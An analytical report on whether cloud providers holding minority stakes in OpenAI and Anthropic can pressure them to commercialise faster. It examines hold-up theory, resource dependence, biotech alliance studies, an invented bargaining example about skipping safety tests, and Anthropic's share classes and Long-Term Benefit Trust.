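# Can a cloud provider with a minority stake push a safety-focused AI lab to commercialise faster?

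## The labs, their cloud investors and the question

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that train large AI models. Both are frontier labs, meaning their models are among the most capable, and both have a public mission in their corporate structure. Both also depend on much larger technology companies. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. These three run the world's largest cloud platforms, which rent out computing over the internet. They sell the labs compute (the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models), resell the labs' models to their own customers, and build competing models.

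A cloud investor is a large cloud provider that holds a minority stake in a lab and also sells it compute. Critics fear that such an investor can push a lab to commercialise faster without casting a vote, because the lab would find it risky to displease the investor. Others think the critics overestimate a minority investor's influence. If the critics are right, the structures meant to put the labs' missions ahead of profit protect those missions less than they appear to.

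### Why the labs need cloud providers, and what the providers gain

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips working together, and serving it to paying users takes more. In 2019 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that its technologies required "a lot of capital for computational power", as GeekWire reported. Brockman thought that building a product, the obvious way to cover the cost, would change the company's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI therefore first presented a cloud provider's money as a way to avoid building products. It released ChatGPT about three years later, but that alone doesn't show who wanted a product.

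The sums are now much larger. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The business journalist 陆 (2026) reports in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* that Amazon alone expected capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, mostly for its cloud business and generative AI. Few other companies can build on that scale.

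In return, a cloud provider gets a stake that may rise in value and a lab that buys its services. Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two companies' shares were worth more than $300 billion at the listing price, against roughly $51 billion invested. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, Fortune (2019) noted that some of the money might return as cloud purchases. In the quarter to 30 September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

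Cloud providers also sell access to the labs' models on their marketplaces and keep a fee. Lichtenberg reported that such sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips and want large users for them. In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would get access to up to one million of Google's chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.

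Most of these gains grow with the lab's sales, so a cloud investor has a motive to want faster commercialisation. But an investor that also sells rival models has some reason to prefer that the lab's next model arrive later or sell less widely. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic is pursuing, Amazon sells its Nova models, and Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

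### The partnerships

OpenAI (2019) announced the first of these partnerships in July 2019, under which Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies have since loosened the arrangement. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026, OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud, while Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and a major shareholder.

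Google invested $300 million in Anthropic at the end of 2022, a deal that the press did not report at the time, according to Fortune (2023). In February 2023 Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic had picked it as preferred cloud provider, and Mollman (2023) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Google's money bought a stake of roughly 10%. On 25 September 2023 Amazon said that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, take a minority stake and offer Anthropic's models through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models.

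Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The labs and their cloud investors no longer pair off as neatly as they did. Amazon said in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft has bought into Anthropic, as 陆 reported. An investor with money in both labs does not obviously gain when one rushes out a model to beat the other.

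### What the investors own

A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company's shares. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake in it at roughly 27% in October 2025. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Neither can decide a close vote, as a shareholder of that size could in an ordinary company, because all their Anthropic stock is in non-voting shares, which carry a claim on the company's value but generally no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, describes the holders of these shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

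Both labs are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects, which gives them discretion to approve or turn down a profitable release. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board.

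### What counts as commercial pressure

Commercial pressure is anything an investor does, or that others expect it to do, that moves a lab towards earlier release, wider sale or looser limits than it would otherwise choose. Without cloud investors, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had less compute and would probably have released weaker models later. In that sense the money sped them up, but giving a lab the means to do what it already wanted is different from pushing it. A fairer comparison is with a lab that received the same compute and capital from a backer indifferent to how soon it sold anything. No such lab exists at this scale, so it is hard to know what OpenAI and Anthropic would have chosen without pressure.

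A lab could come under pressure from its investor's formal rights, from its dependence on the investor for supply or money, or from its own anticipation of what the investor wants.

Formal rights include votes, board seats, vetoes and any other power that a contract gives an investor over the lab's decisions. Consultation rights are among the weakest, because they let an investor be heard but not block a decision. Formal rights are the easiest for an outsider to check because they have to be written down.

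A lab's dependence on a cloud provider gives the provider leverage, the ability to make a refusal hurt the lab, even if the provider never threatens anything. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own compute needs first, or those of other customers, including "competitors in which they have invested", as Lichtenberg reported. Funding can also create leverage. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This is milestone-conditioned investment, in which the investor pays in stages as the lab meets agreed goals. A revenue target gives a lab a reason to sell more, although it would hardly affect a lab that expected to pass it anyway. Committed cloud spending, a lab's promise to buy a set amount of cloud services, also adds pressure,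 because the lab must find the revenue to pay the bill whether or not anyone at the provider asks it to hurry.

Labs also have leverage over their cloud providers. 陆 estimated that OpenAI supplied perhaps 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026, so a rupture would hurt Microsoft badly. A lab with several suppliers can also more easily refuse one of them. In a 2026 funding statement republished by the investment fund GIC, Anthropic listed compute agreements with Amazon, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and with SpaceX. How much that helps depends on whether the other suppliers have spare capacity during a dispute.

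Anticipation requires no action by the investor. Suppose a lab's safety team asks for another month of testing just before the managers negotiate for their next block of data-centre capacity. The managers guess that the provider would be unhappy about a delay, so they refuse. The provider's staff never asked for this and may not have wanted it. An investigator who read every contract and message between the two companies would find no evidence of the provider's influence.

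### Other reasons to hurry

OpenAI and Anthropic would have reasons to move fast, including competition, even if no cloud provider owned a share in either. Mowshowitz reads the Anthropic filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants most measures to slow down to bind the whole industry. A lab that believes this would need little pressure from an investor to move fast.

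Customers also create pressure to commercialise. Anthropic (2026) reported that its run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with it had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. Anthropic gave this growth as its reason for signing what was then its largest compute commitment. By that account, customer demand grew before Anthropic became more dependent on Google.

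Other shareholders want growth too. Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter has no cloud platform, spoke in Anthropic's funding statement of the "enormous opportunity ahead", and since November 2026 the company has also had public shareholders to satisfy. The labs have their own reason to seek revenue. Whoever owns their shares, they need enormous revenue to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Brockman told Fortune in 2019 that the point of licensing was to fund that effort.

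A fast release is therefore weak evidence of investor pressure on its own. A date that suits Amazon may also suit Anthropic's customers, other shareholders and researchers. Stronger evidence would be a decision that benefited the cloud investor and hardly anyone else. If the lab gave up revenue that its investor wanted, that would count against the idea that the investor was pushing it successfully.

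### The main positions

The labs say that they are independent. In November 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its review of Google's investment in Anthropic after finding no material influence. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in the East Anglian Daily Times, said that Anthropic was "an independent company" and that its investors did not diminish its "corporate governance independence" or its freedom to work with others. Brockman had made a similar point about Microsoft in 2019, saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. In a joint statement in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their new terms would help each company to pursue innovation and growth independently.

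These statements address the right to refuse, but not the consequences of refusing. Anthropic was more guarded in its prospectus, where it called the conflicts of interest with its cloud partners "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of there, so the warning is not an admission that an investor has influenced its decisions. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, went further in November 2026 and said that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

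In May 2024, a coalition of civil society groups including Foxglove, the Open Markets Institute and ARTICLE 19 responded to the CMA's request for comments on several AI deals. Their response, *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), argued that large technology companies were bringing AI startups "under their control" through deals built to escape merger review. The groups asked the CMA to test for material influence, the lowest level of control in UK merger law, which means the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without fully controlling the company.

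In Amazon's case, the coalition pointed out that Anthropic relied on Amazon as its primary cloud provider, apparently had to use Amazon's chips, gave Amazon's customers early access to some model features, and had received a $4 billion investment from Amazon. These all concern dependence or privileged access, and none gives Amazon the right to decide what Anthropic releases. The coalition's argument therefore depends on the claim that leaving Amazon would be too expensive for Anthropic.

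The coalition's most direct example of a changed strategy involved another company, Mistral, a French lab known for publishing its models openly. Mistral launched a closed model on the day it announced a partnership with Microsoft, and the coalition took this as a sign that Microsoft had already influenced it. The timing is suggestive, but Mistral must have trained the model before the announcement, and it had its own reasons to want a model it could charge for.

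CCIA, a technology industry association, took the opposite view in its response to the CMA's questions about Amazon and Anthropic. It stressed that Amazon was taking a minority stake, Anthropic would remain a separate company, the deal contained no exclusivity commitment, and Anthropic had other partners and could find more. CCIA argued that an investment makes a partnership resemble a merger only if the investor gains real influence over commercial strategy, and that the objective signs of such influence are a majority of the equity, board seats or veto rights. It also warned that merger reviews of minority investments would deter investors, leaving young labs less able to compete with the largest companies.

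Its point about exclusivity is the strongest part of the reply, because a lab that can take its business elsewhere has less to fear from any one supplier. The coalition answered that switching costs can create exclusivity in practice even where the contract does not require it. This factual disagreement is about how long a lab would need to move its training and customers to another cloud and what it would lose meanwhile, and neither submission includes a figure for either.

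Both sides were also arguing about competition rather than safety. The coalition feared, among other things, that Amazon's money would discourage Anthropic from developing products that compete with Amazon's own. An investor with that kind of influence might slow a lab down in some markets and hurry it in others, so proof that Amazon could influence Anthropic would not show that it had made Anthropic release anything sooner.

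## How a supplier without votes could gain influence: theory and studies of other industries

How easily Anthropic could leave Amazon depends on switching costs, which economists have studied since the 1970s in industries from coal to car parts. Sociologists and political scientists have described other ways a supplier can gain a say in a customer's decisions without holding votes.

### The hold-up problem

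Companies often have to tailor an investment to one trading partner. A power station beside a coal mine is worth much less if the mine stops selling to it. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that such an investment changes the bargaining between the two sides. The electricity company can choose among several mines before it builds. In what economists call the hold-up problem, the mine can demand a higher price once the station is built, up to the point where the company would do better to abandon the site.

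A long contract gives some protection, but no contract can cover every future event. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory on that gap in papers of 1986 and 1990. In their models, whoever owns an asset decides everything about its use that the contract leaves open. When the two sides renegotiate, each gets what it could earn alone plus half of what they gain by working together. For a lab and its cloud provider, that gives:

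lab's share = L + ½ (V − L − P)

V is what the lab and the provider earn together, L is what the lab could earn without the provider, and P is what the provider could earn without the lab. If the lab writes its training software for the provider's chips, V may rise, but L falls because the lab would have to redo the work to switch providers. Each one-dollar fall in L reduces what the lab gets from the bargain by 50 cents, even if the provider never threatens to stop supplying it.

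By this reasoning, a provider gains more influence over a lab from owning the data centres the lab uses than from owning shares in it. Suppose a provider agrees to supply a lab with some new capacity during the year, but the contract doesn't specify which of the provider's customers gets the first building. The provider can then decide, even if it owns no stake in the lab.

Hold-up can also hurt the provider. A cloud company that builds a campus for one lab, full of chips that few other customers know how to use, has less bargaining power once it has spent the money. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) reports that companies that finance biotechnology research also commonly fear that the research firm will spend the money on its other projects.

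Hold-up theory is mainly about money. A provider in a strong bargaining position could ask for a higher price or a larger fee on the models it resells. It would ask for an earlier release only if that was worth more to it than the money it could get instead. So the theory explains why a lab might have to give something up, but not why it would give up testing time.

### Dependence on a scarce resource

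A lab could depend on a provider without tailoring anything to it, because chips are scarce. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed the theory of resource dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organisation responds most to whoever controls what it needs to survive. A supplier's influence grows with the importance of the resource and with the supplier's freedom to decide who gets it, and shrinks as the customer finds other sources.

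This kind of influence extends beyond price. Managers learn what the people who control the scarce resource care about and take it into account. They also try to become less dependent, for example by finding other suppliers. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) points out that the theory explains why companies enter such relationships but neglects why they hesitate. A startup that needs a large company's money and factories may hesitate because that company could take its technology.

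Dependence can be mutual, as it is between OpenAI and Microsoft, so a supplier's influence depends largely on which side could replace the other sooner. While chips are scarce, a provider can probably find another tenant for a data centre faster than a lab can find another data centre. But resource dependence alone is no reason to expect a lab to commercialise faster, since a lab that depended on a cautious supplier would presumably become more cautious.

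### Anticipated reactions

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich observed that people often avoid a course of action because they expect someone powerful to object. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz extended this idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) with the example of a professor who privately decides to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting. He then says nothing, so the minutes would show no disagreement. He may fear that his superiors would think him disloyal, or he may expect to find no allies.

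A lab that never discusses a longer testing period may likewise be anticipating its cloud investor's reaction, or its staff may think longer testing is unnecessary. Critics of Bachrach and Baratz, including the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger, replied that researchers had no reliable way to study decisions that never came up.

Still, managers will give way in advance only if they believe they know what the investor wants and that it could and would penalise a refusal. Arithmetic helps to show when that belief would be reasonable.

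### A bargaining example

All the figures in this example are invented. A lab worth $600 billion rents all its compute from one cloud provider, which owns 15% of the lab. The lab pays $20 billion a year for its current capacity and earns $40 billion a year in sales from it. In January the provider is due to hand over a new building, which would add $12 billion to the lab's annual sales and $6 billion to its annual rent.

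Suppose a lab has finished a model, and its safety team wants three more months of testing. The managers think the tests would save the lab an expected $3 billion in losses from accidents and cost it $1 billion in delayed sales, a net gain of $2 billion. The cloud investor would earn an extra $1 billion if the lab skipped the tests, mostly from reselling the model and renting out the machines that run it.

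Suppose the provider threatens to switch off half of the lab's current capacity for three months. The lab would lose $5 billion in sales and save $2.5 billion in rent. Many customers would leave for good, and the lab's market value might fall by $60 billion. The provider's stake would then lose $9 billion in value, and the provider would also lose the $2.5 billion in rent, because it could not find new tenants so quickly. It would lose $11.5 billion to gain $1 billion. The lab's managers can work this out too, so they have little reason to believe the threat. A cloud company that switched off a customer during a dispute would also alarm its other customers and probably face a lawsuit.

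Now suppose the provider hands over the new building in July instead of January. The lab loses $6 billion in sales and saves $3 billion in rent, so it is $3 billion worse off. Another customer pays $2.8 billion to use the building for those six months, so the provider loses $0.2 billion in rent. Its stake also exposes it to 15% of the lab's loss, or $0.45 billion. The delay therefore costs the provider $0.65 billion in total, less than a quarter of what it costs the lab. If the lab's managers are sure the provider would deliver late if they refused to skip the tests, they will skip them, because the tests are worth only $2 billion.

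The result changes if the lab has a second supplier. If another cloud company can replace two-thirds of the missing capacity for an extra $0.2 billion, the late building costs the lab $1.2 billion instead of $3 billion. The lab can then refuse, because $1.2 billion is less than the tests are worth.

| What the provider does (invented figures) | Loss to the lab | Rent the investor loses | Loss on the investor's stake | Investor's total cost |
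|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off half of current capacity for three months | $60bn | $2.5bn | $9bn | $11.5bn |
| Delivers the new building six months late | $3bn | $0.2bn | $0.45bn | $0.65bn |
| Delivers it six months late to a lab with a second supplier | $1.2bn | $0.2bn | $0.18bn | $0.38bn |

In practice, the managers would have to guess how the provider would react. If the lab had only one supplier, they would give up tests worth $2 billion only if they thought the chance of a late delivery was above two-thirds. They would give up an extra week of tests worth $0.3 billion if they thought the chance was 10%, or 25% if the lab had a second supplier. This leverage would therefore matter most in small decisions, even if the provider never mentioned it.

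The threat of late delivery also has a weakness, because once the lab has refused, making it wait costs the provider $0.65 billion and does not bring the release forward. The provider would do it only to make the lab more compliant in later disputes. But new data centres are often late for ordinary reasons, such as a slow grid connection, so a provider could move a lab down the queue without announcing a punishment or clearly breaking a contract. The lab might also mistake an ordinary delay for a punishment.

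In this example, owning shares gives the investor less reason to deliver late. Late delivery would cost it only $0.2 billion if it had no stake. With a 27% stake, the size of Microsoft's holding in OpenAI, it would lose about $1 billion, as much as it hoped to gain. Lasting damage to the lab would also deter the investor. If customers who could not get service in spring never came back and the lab's value fell by $20 billion, an investor with 15% would lose $3 billion on its shares. The investor can therefore credibly threaten late delivery only if the delay is mild enough for the lab to recover.

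### Whether the investor would want speed

The investor's $1 billion gain from an early release leaves out the risk of an accident. Suppose that skipping the tests raises the chance of a serious accident or scandal by one percentage point, and that either would halve the lab's value. The investor would lose $45 billion on its stake, so the added risk costs it $0.45 billion on average. That reduces its gain to $0.55 billion, which is less than the $0.65 billion that a late delivery would cost it. If skipping the tests raised the risk by a little over two percentage points, the investor would want the tests too.

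A cloud investor also sells the lab's models under its own name, so its customers would blame it for a faulty one. Yet it bears only 15% of the shareholders' loss and very little of the harm to the public, while it keeps its resale fees and rent for itself. In the example, skipping the tests costs the lab $2 billion and still leaves the cloud investor $0.55 billion better off. An investor in this position would want some testing, but less than the lab's other shareholders would. Its preference would also depend on who represents it, because a sales manager with a quarterly target may count the fees and overlook the risk.

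### What a shortage of money costs a research firm

Small biotechnology firms have long relied on large drug companies to pay for research, and economists have been able to read many of their contracts. In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) examined 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995. They listed 25 control rights, such as the right to manage clinical trials or to end a project, and counted how many each contract gave to the company that paid.

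Research firms with more money gave away fewer rights. In Lerner and Merges's regressions, each additional $100 million of shareholders' equity in the research firm was associated with about one fewer right for the paying company. The association remained after they controlled for the year of signing and earlier dealings between the two companies. But even their fullest models explained only about a tenth of the variation between contracts.

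One of their case studies shows how bad the terms could get for a company short of cash. In January 1978 ALZA, which developed ways of delivering drugs into the body, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy obtained eight of the 11 seats on ALZA's board, 80% of the votes and the power to block its other alliances. Even so, ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions. In November 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back. An investor without votes would presumably need at least some cooperation from a lab's staff, since researchers could frustrate even an owner with 80% of the votes.

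Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, looked at deals signed when the stock market was putting little money into biotechnology. In these periods, small firms seemed more likely to pay for research through an alliance with a large company. An earlier version of the study (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) found that the deals from these periods that gave the large partner most of the control turned out significantly worse than other alliances. The two sides were also especially likely to renegotiate those deals if markets recovered. *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, an extract from the book *The Business of Biotechnology*, reports that alliances signed when funding was scarce were less likely to produce a drug approved by the US regulator.

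One explanation, from a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, is that a project may go best when the research firm keeps control, but a firm short of money cannot insist on it. Another is that the firms that had to sign in bad times were weaker and had poorer projects. The renegotiations fit the first explanation better, because firms with poor projects would have had little to bargain with even after markets improved.

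Working with a large company did not in itself harm research. *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* (Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough, 2002) found that drugs two companies developed together were more likely to advance in clinical trials than drugs one company developed alone. Biotechnology firms that signed such deals also received substantially higher valuations from other investors.

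The studies suggest looking at how badly an AI lab needed money when it signed. In March 1991 the managers of ImmuLogic, another firm that Lerner and Merges studied, feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic had almost run out of cash. So they sold shares to the public in May, and in December they signed an alliance that let them keep an equal role in planning US marketing. Anthropic's stock market listing should have strengthened its position in a similar way. But Anthropic needs finished data centres, which only a few companies can supply, whereas many investors could supply the money ImmuLogic needed.

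Biotechnology provides weaker evidence that a funder can speed up commercialisation. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so a partner that wants to move faster has less room to cut testing than it would at an AI lab. Many paying companies also secured the power to stop work. In the contracts that Lerner and Merges read, for each other right a paying company could hold, at least 86% of the contracts granting that right also let the company shelve the project. Strategic funders evidently wanted to be able to cancel a product as well as to get one early.

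### What strategic investors get without board seats

Large companies also buy minority stakes in startups, a practice known as corporate venture capital. The economist Thomas Hellmann argued in 2002 that such an investor has good reason to help a startup whose product raises demand for the investor's own products, and may hinder one whose product competes with them. A cloud provider that invests in an AI lab has both motives, because it both supplies the lab and competes with it.

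In *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, Masulis and Nahata (2009) tested Hellmann's ideas on 177 US startups that went public between 1996 and 2001. They compared each startup's detailed product codes with those of its corporate investors and found that 45% of the 273 pairings were between competitors. By that test, Google and Anthropic would probably count as competitors.

The startups were wary of such investors. After allowing for the size of each stake and the amount invested, Masulis and Nahata found that startups gave competitors a smaller share of board seats and charged them more for their shares. Founders and managers also kept more seats when a competitor had invested. At the median startup, corporate investors had no board seats. The non-voting shares that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic fit this pattern but limit the investors' control further.

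These startups had all reached the stock market, so the sample would miss any startup that a competitor had bought into and then ruined. Masulis and Nahata acknowledge this, but reply that competitors made up nearly as large a share of their sample as investors with complementary products. Their study is good evidence that founders see a danger in investors who compete with them and bargain over it, but it does not measure how often those investors got what they wanted.

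However, an investor may have influence even without a board seat. Corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they often preferred to stay off the board. A director has legal duties to the startup, so an investor without a director on the board is freer to pursue its own interests. One investor said that its stakes had "definitely given us leverage in negotiating contracts" with startups and a say in product development. This is a direct account of a minority investor influencing a startup's products, but it comes from an interview and concerns companies much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

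Some evidence suggests that startups with corporate investors behave differently. *Strategic Shareholders and IPO Disclosure*, a study of venture-backed companies that went public between 1996 and 2014, found that those with a corporate investor were more likely to black out important information in their prospectuses. The investor may have wanted to keep its own plans from rivals, but startups that attract corporate investors may also have more confidential information to protect.

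A strategic investor can also profit from a stake without changing what the startup does. *Building Relationships Early* (Hellmann, Lindsey and Puri, 2004) studied American banks that bought into startups between 1980 and 2000. The law limited these holdings. Under one of the two main routes open to banks, a bank's parent company could hold no more than 5% of a startup's voting shares. The banks favoured industries in which companies borrow heavily, and the startups they backed were more likely than others to take out large loans later.

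Hellmann and colleagues then looked at 279 startups that had taken investment from a bank and later borrowed. On average, a bank lent to 16.5% of the companies in its own portfolio and to 7.4% of the whole group. The link between investing and lending remained when they compared different banks' chances of lending to the same company. The startups seem to have benefited too, because they paid 0.18 to 0.27 percentage points less on loans from their own investors than on similar loans from other banks. That estimate is less certain, and some of the methods used to produce it gave results that were not statistically significant at the usual level.

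Amazon, Google and Microsoft may likewise have bought their stakes largely to win a big customer for their data centres. Such an investor wants the lab to use a lot of computing for many years, and that demand can come from long training runs as well as from early releases. The comparison is loose, because a startup could borrow from any bank, while a lab has few suppliers to choose from.

### How startups protect themselves

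Katila and colleagues also studied when startups accept money from a large company that might take advantage of them. They followed 701 American technology startups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. A corporate investor took part in about one round in five, and 55% of the startups had one at some point.

Need for resources was a large part of why startups accepted corporate investors. When the amount a startup was raising went up by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies), the probability that a corporate investor took part rose by 10%. When the need for factories and equipment went up by one standard deviation, the probability rose by 4%. Startups in industries with strong patents were not significantly more likely to accept corporate money. Katila and colleagues say that startups relied on secrecy and timing as defences.

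Secrecy is harder for an AI lab because its models run in its investor's data centres, so it has to rely on contracts and encryption to protect them. A startup can also protect itself by not taking corporate money until it has a finished product and settled plans, which an investor would find harder to redirect. One venture capitalist warned in an interview that a startup which takes corporate money too early "becomes a development arm for the corporation". A startup that waits usually has other backers too, and venture capital firms were present in 84% of the rounds that included a corporate investor.

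OpenAI and Anthropic each took a cloud provider's money before releasing ChatGPT and Claude. Neither could have put off taking such an investment for as long as a software startup might, because each needed a lot of computing power to build a product at all.

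## What the governance documents prevent and what they leave open

A lab that cannot delay taking a cloud provider's money can still limit the rights that come with it. Anthropic has done this mainly through its share classes, and OpenAI through a nonprofit that appoints its directors. Both arrangements keep cloud investors off the board, but they don't cover what a provider charges for compute, when it delivers the compute, or whether it invests again.

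### Anthropic's five classes of shares

In its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic described five classes of common stock. Classes F and T consist of a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
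| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |

The board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust fills four and shareholders fill the other three in a general vote. The founders' single share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined, so the trust and the founders can together choose the whole board.

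The founders' voting majority could lapse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. They lose their voting share once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that shareholders could not replace all the directors at once.

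Amazon and Google would still have no vote after that. Class N shares generally become Class A shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon's shares would gain votes only after Amazon had sold them. Delaware law does let holders of non-voting shares vote on some changes to a company's charter, such as one that would damage their own class. Amazon and Google probably hold most of Class N, so they could block such a change. This protects the value of their investment but doesn't affect when Anthropic releases a model.

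### How much Amazon and Google own

In its preliminary filing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). The final prospectus put the stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%. The changes probably reflect a larger offering and a higher price. Google was spending about $10 billion on new shares, which would have bought 135 million at the $74 assumed in the preliminary filing but only about 120 million at $83. Anthropic (2026) then announced that the banks running the sale had exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, which lowers each stake by less than 0.2 percentage points.

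Both investors also have contracts that limit their holdings. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that court documents showed Google owned about 14% of Anthropic and could own at most 15%. Amazon holds notes, a form of debt, that it can convert into shares only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the listing. The cap presumably uses a wider count of Anthropic's shares than the 14.6% figure does. Full conversion would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, so Amazon stands to gain or lose more from changes in Anthropic's value than its current stake suggests. Because Amazon can waive the cap, it does little to protect Anthropic.

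### Who can change the board or the trust

The trust generally has the power to remove the directors it elects. Its trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, and each serves a one-year term that the trustees can renew without limit. Zinner reports that they must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so Anthropic's management learns of a new trustee in advance. She can serve on it because the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's rule that only independent directors may be members. Amazon and Google have no role in choosing trustees.

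The trust can also lack in practice the majority it has on paper. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was vacant, so its directors held three of the six occupied seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. But loops found no such power in the charter in force just before the listing. That charter required the trust's own consent, as well as large majorities in several classes of stock, to turn the trust's share into an ordinary one. loops concluded that any way around the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

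Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its registration statement. Mowshowitz read the statement and concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the employees' Class E shares give them a check on both the founders and the trustees. Employees who join a competitor lose those shares, presumably including anyone who leaves for Google or Amazon. On Mowshowitz's reading, a cloud investor has no formal role in amending or abolishing the trust.

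Investors had somewhat more say before the listing. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier version of the charter, certain decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. This gave outside investors some power to obstruct those decisions, but only when less than 61% of the board supported them. The September 2026 charter no longer contained the rule.

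### Criticism of the trust

Much of the criticism came before Anthropic published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an AI Lab Watch post, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, also called Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and subject to investors' influence.

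Some readers of the AI Lab Watch post replied that legal limits on a power don't eliminate it. A clause that lets long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement was also disputed. One reader had heard that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules.

Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described a body that could block major decisions under terms the public had not seen. Anthropic answered much of this complaint about secrecy by filing the agreement. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Amazon and Google also cannot abolish the trust by vote. The founders remain a possible threat to it, and they may want to commercialise faster for their own reasons.

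Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic described the trustees' expertise as covering AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but these four seem stronger in the last three than in AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

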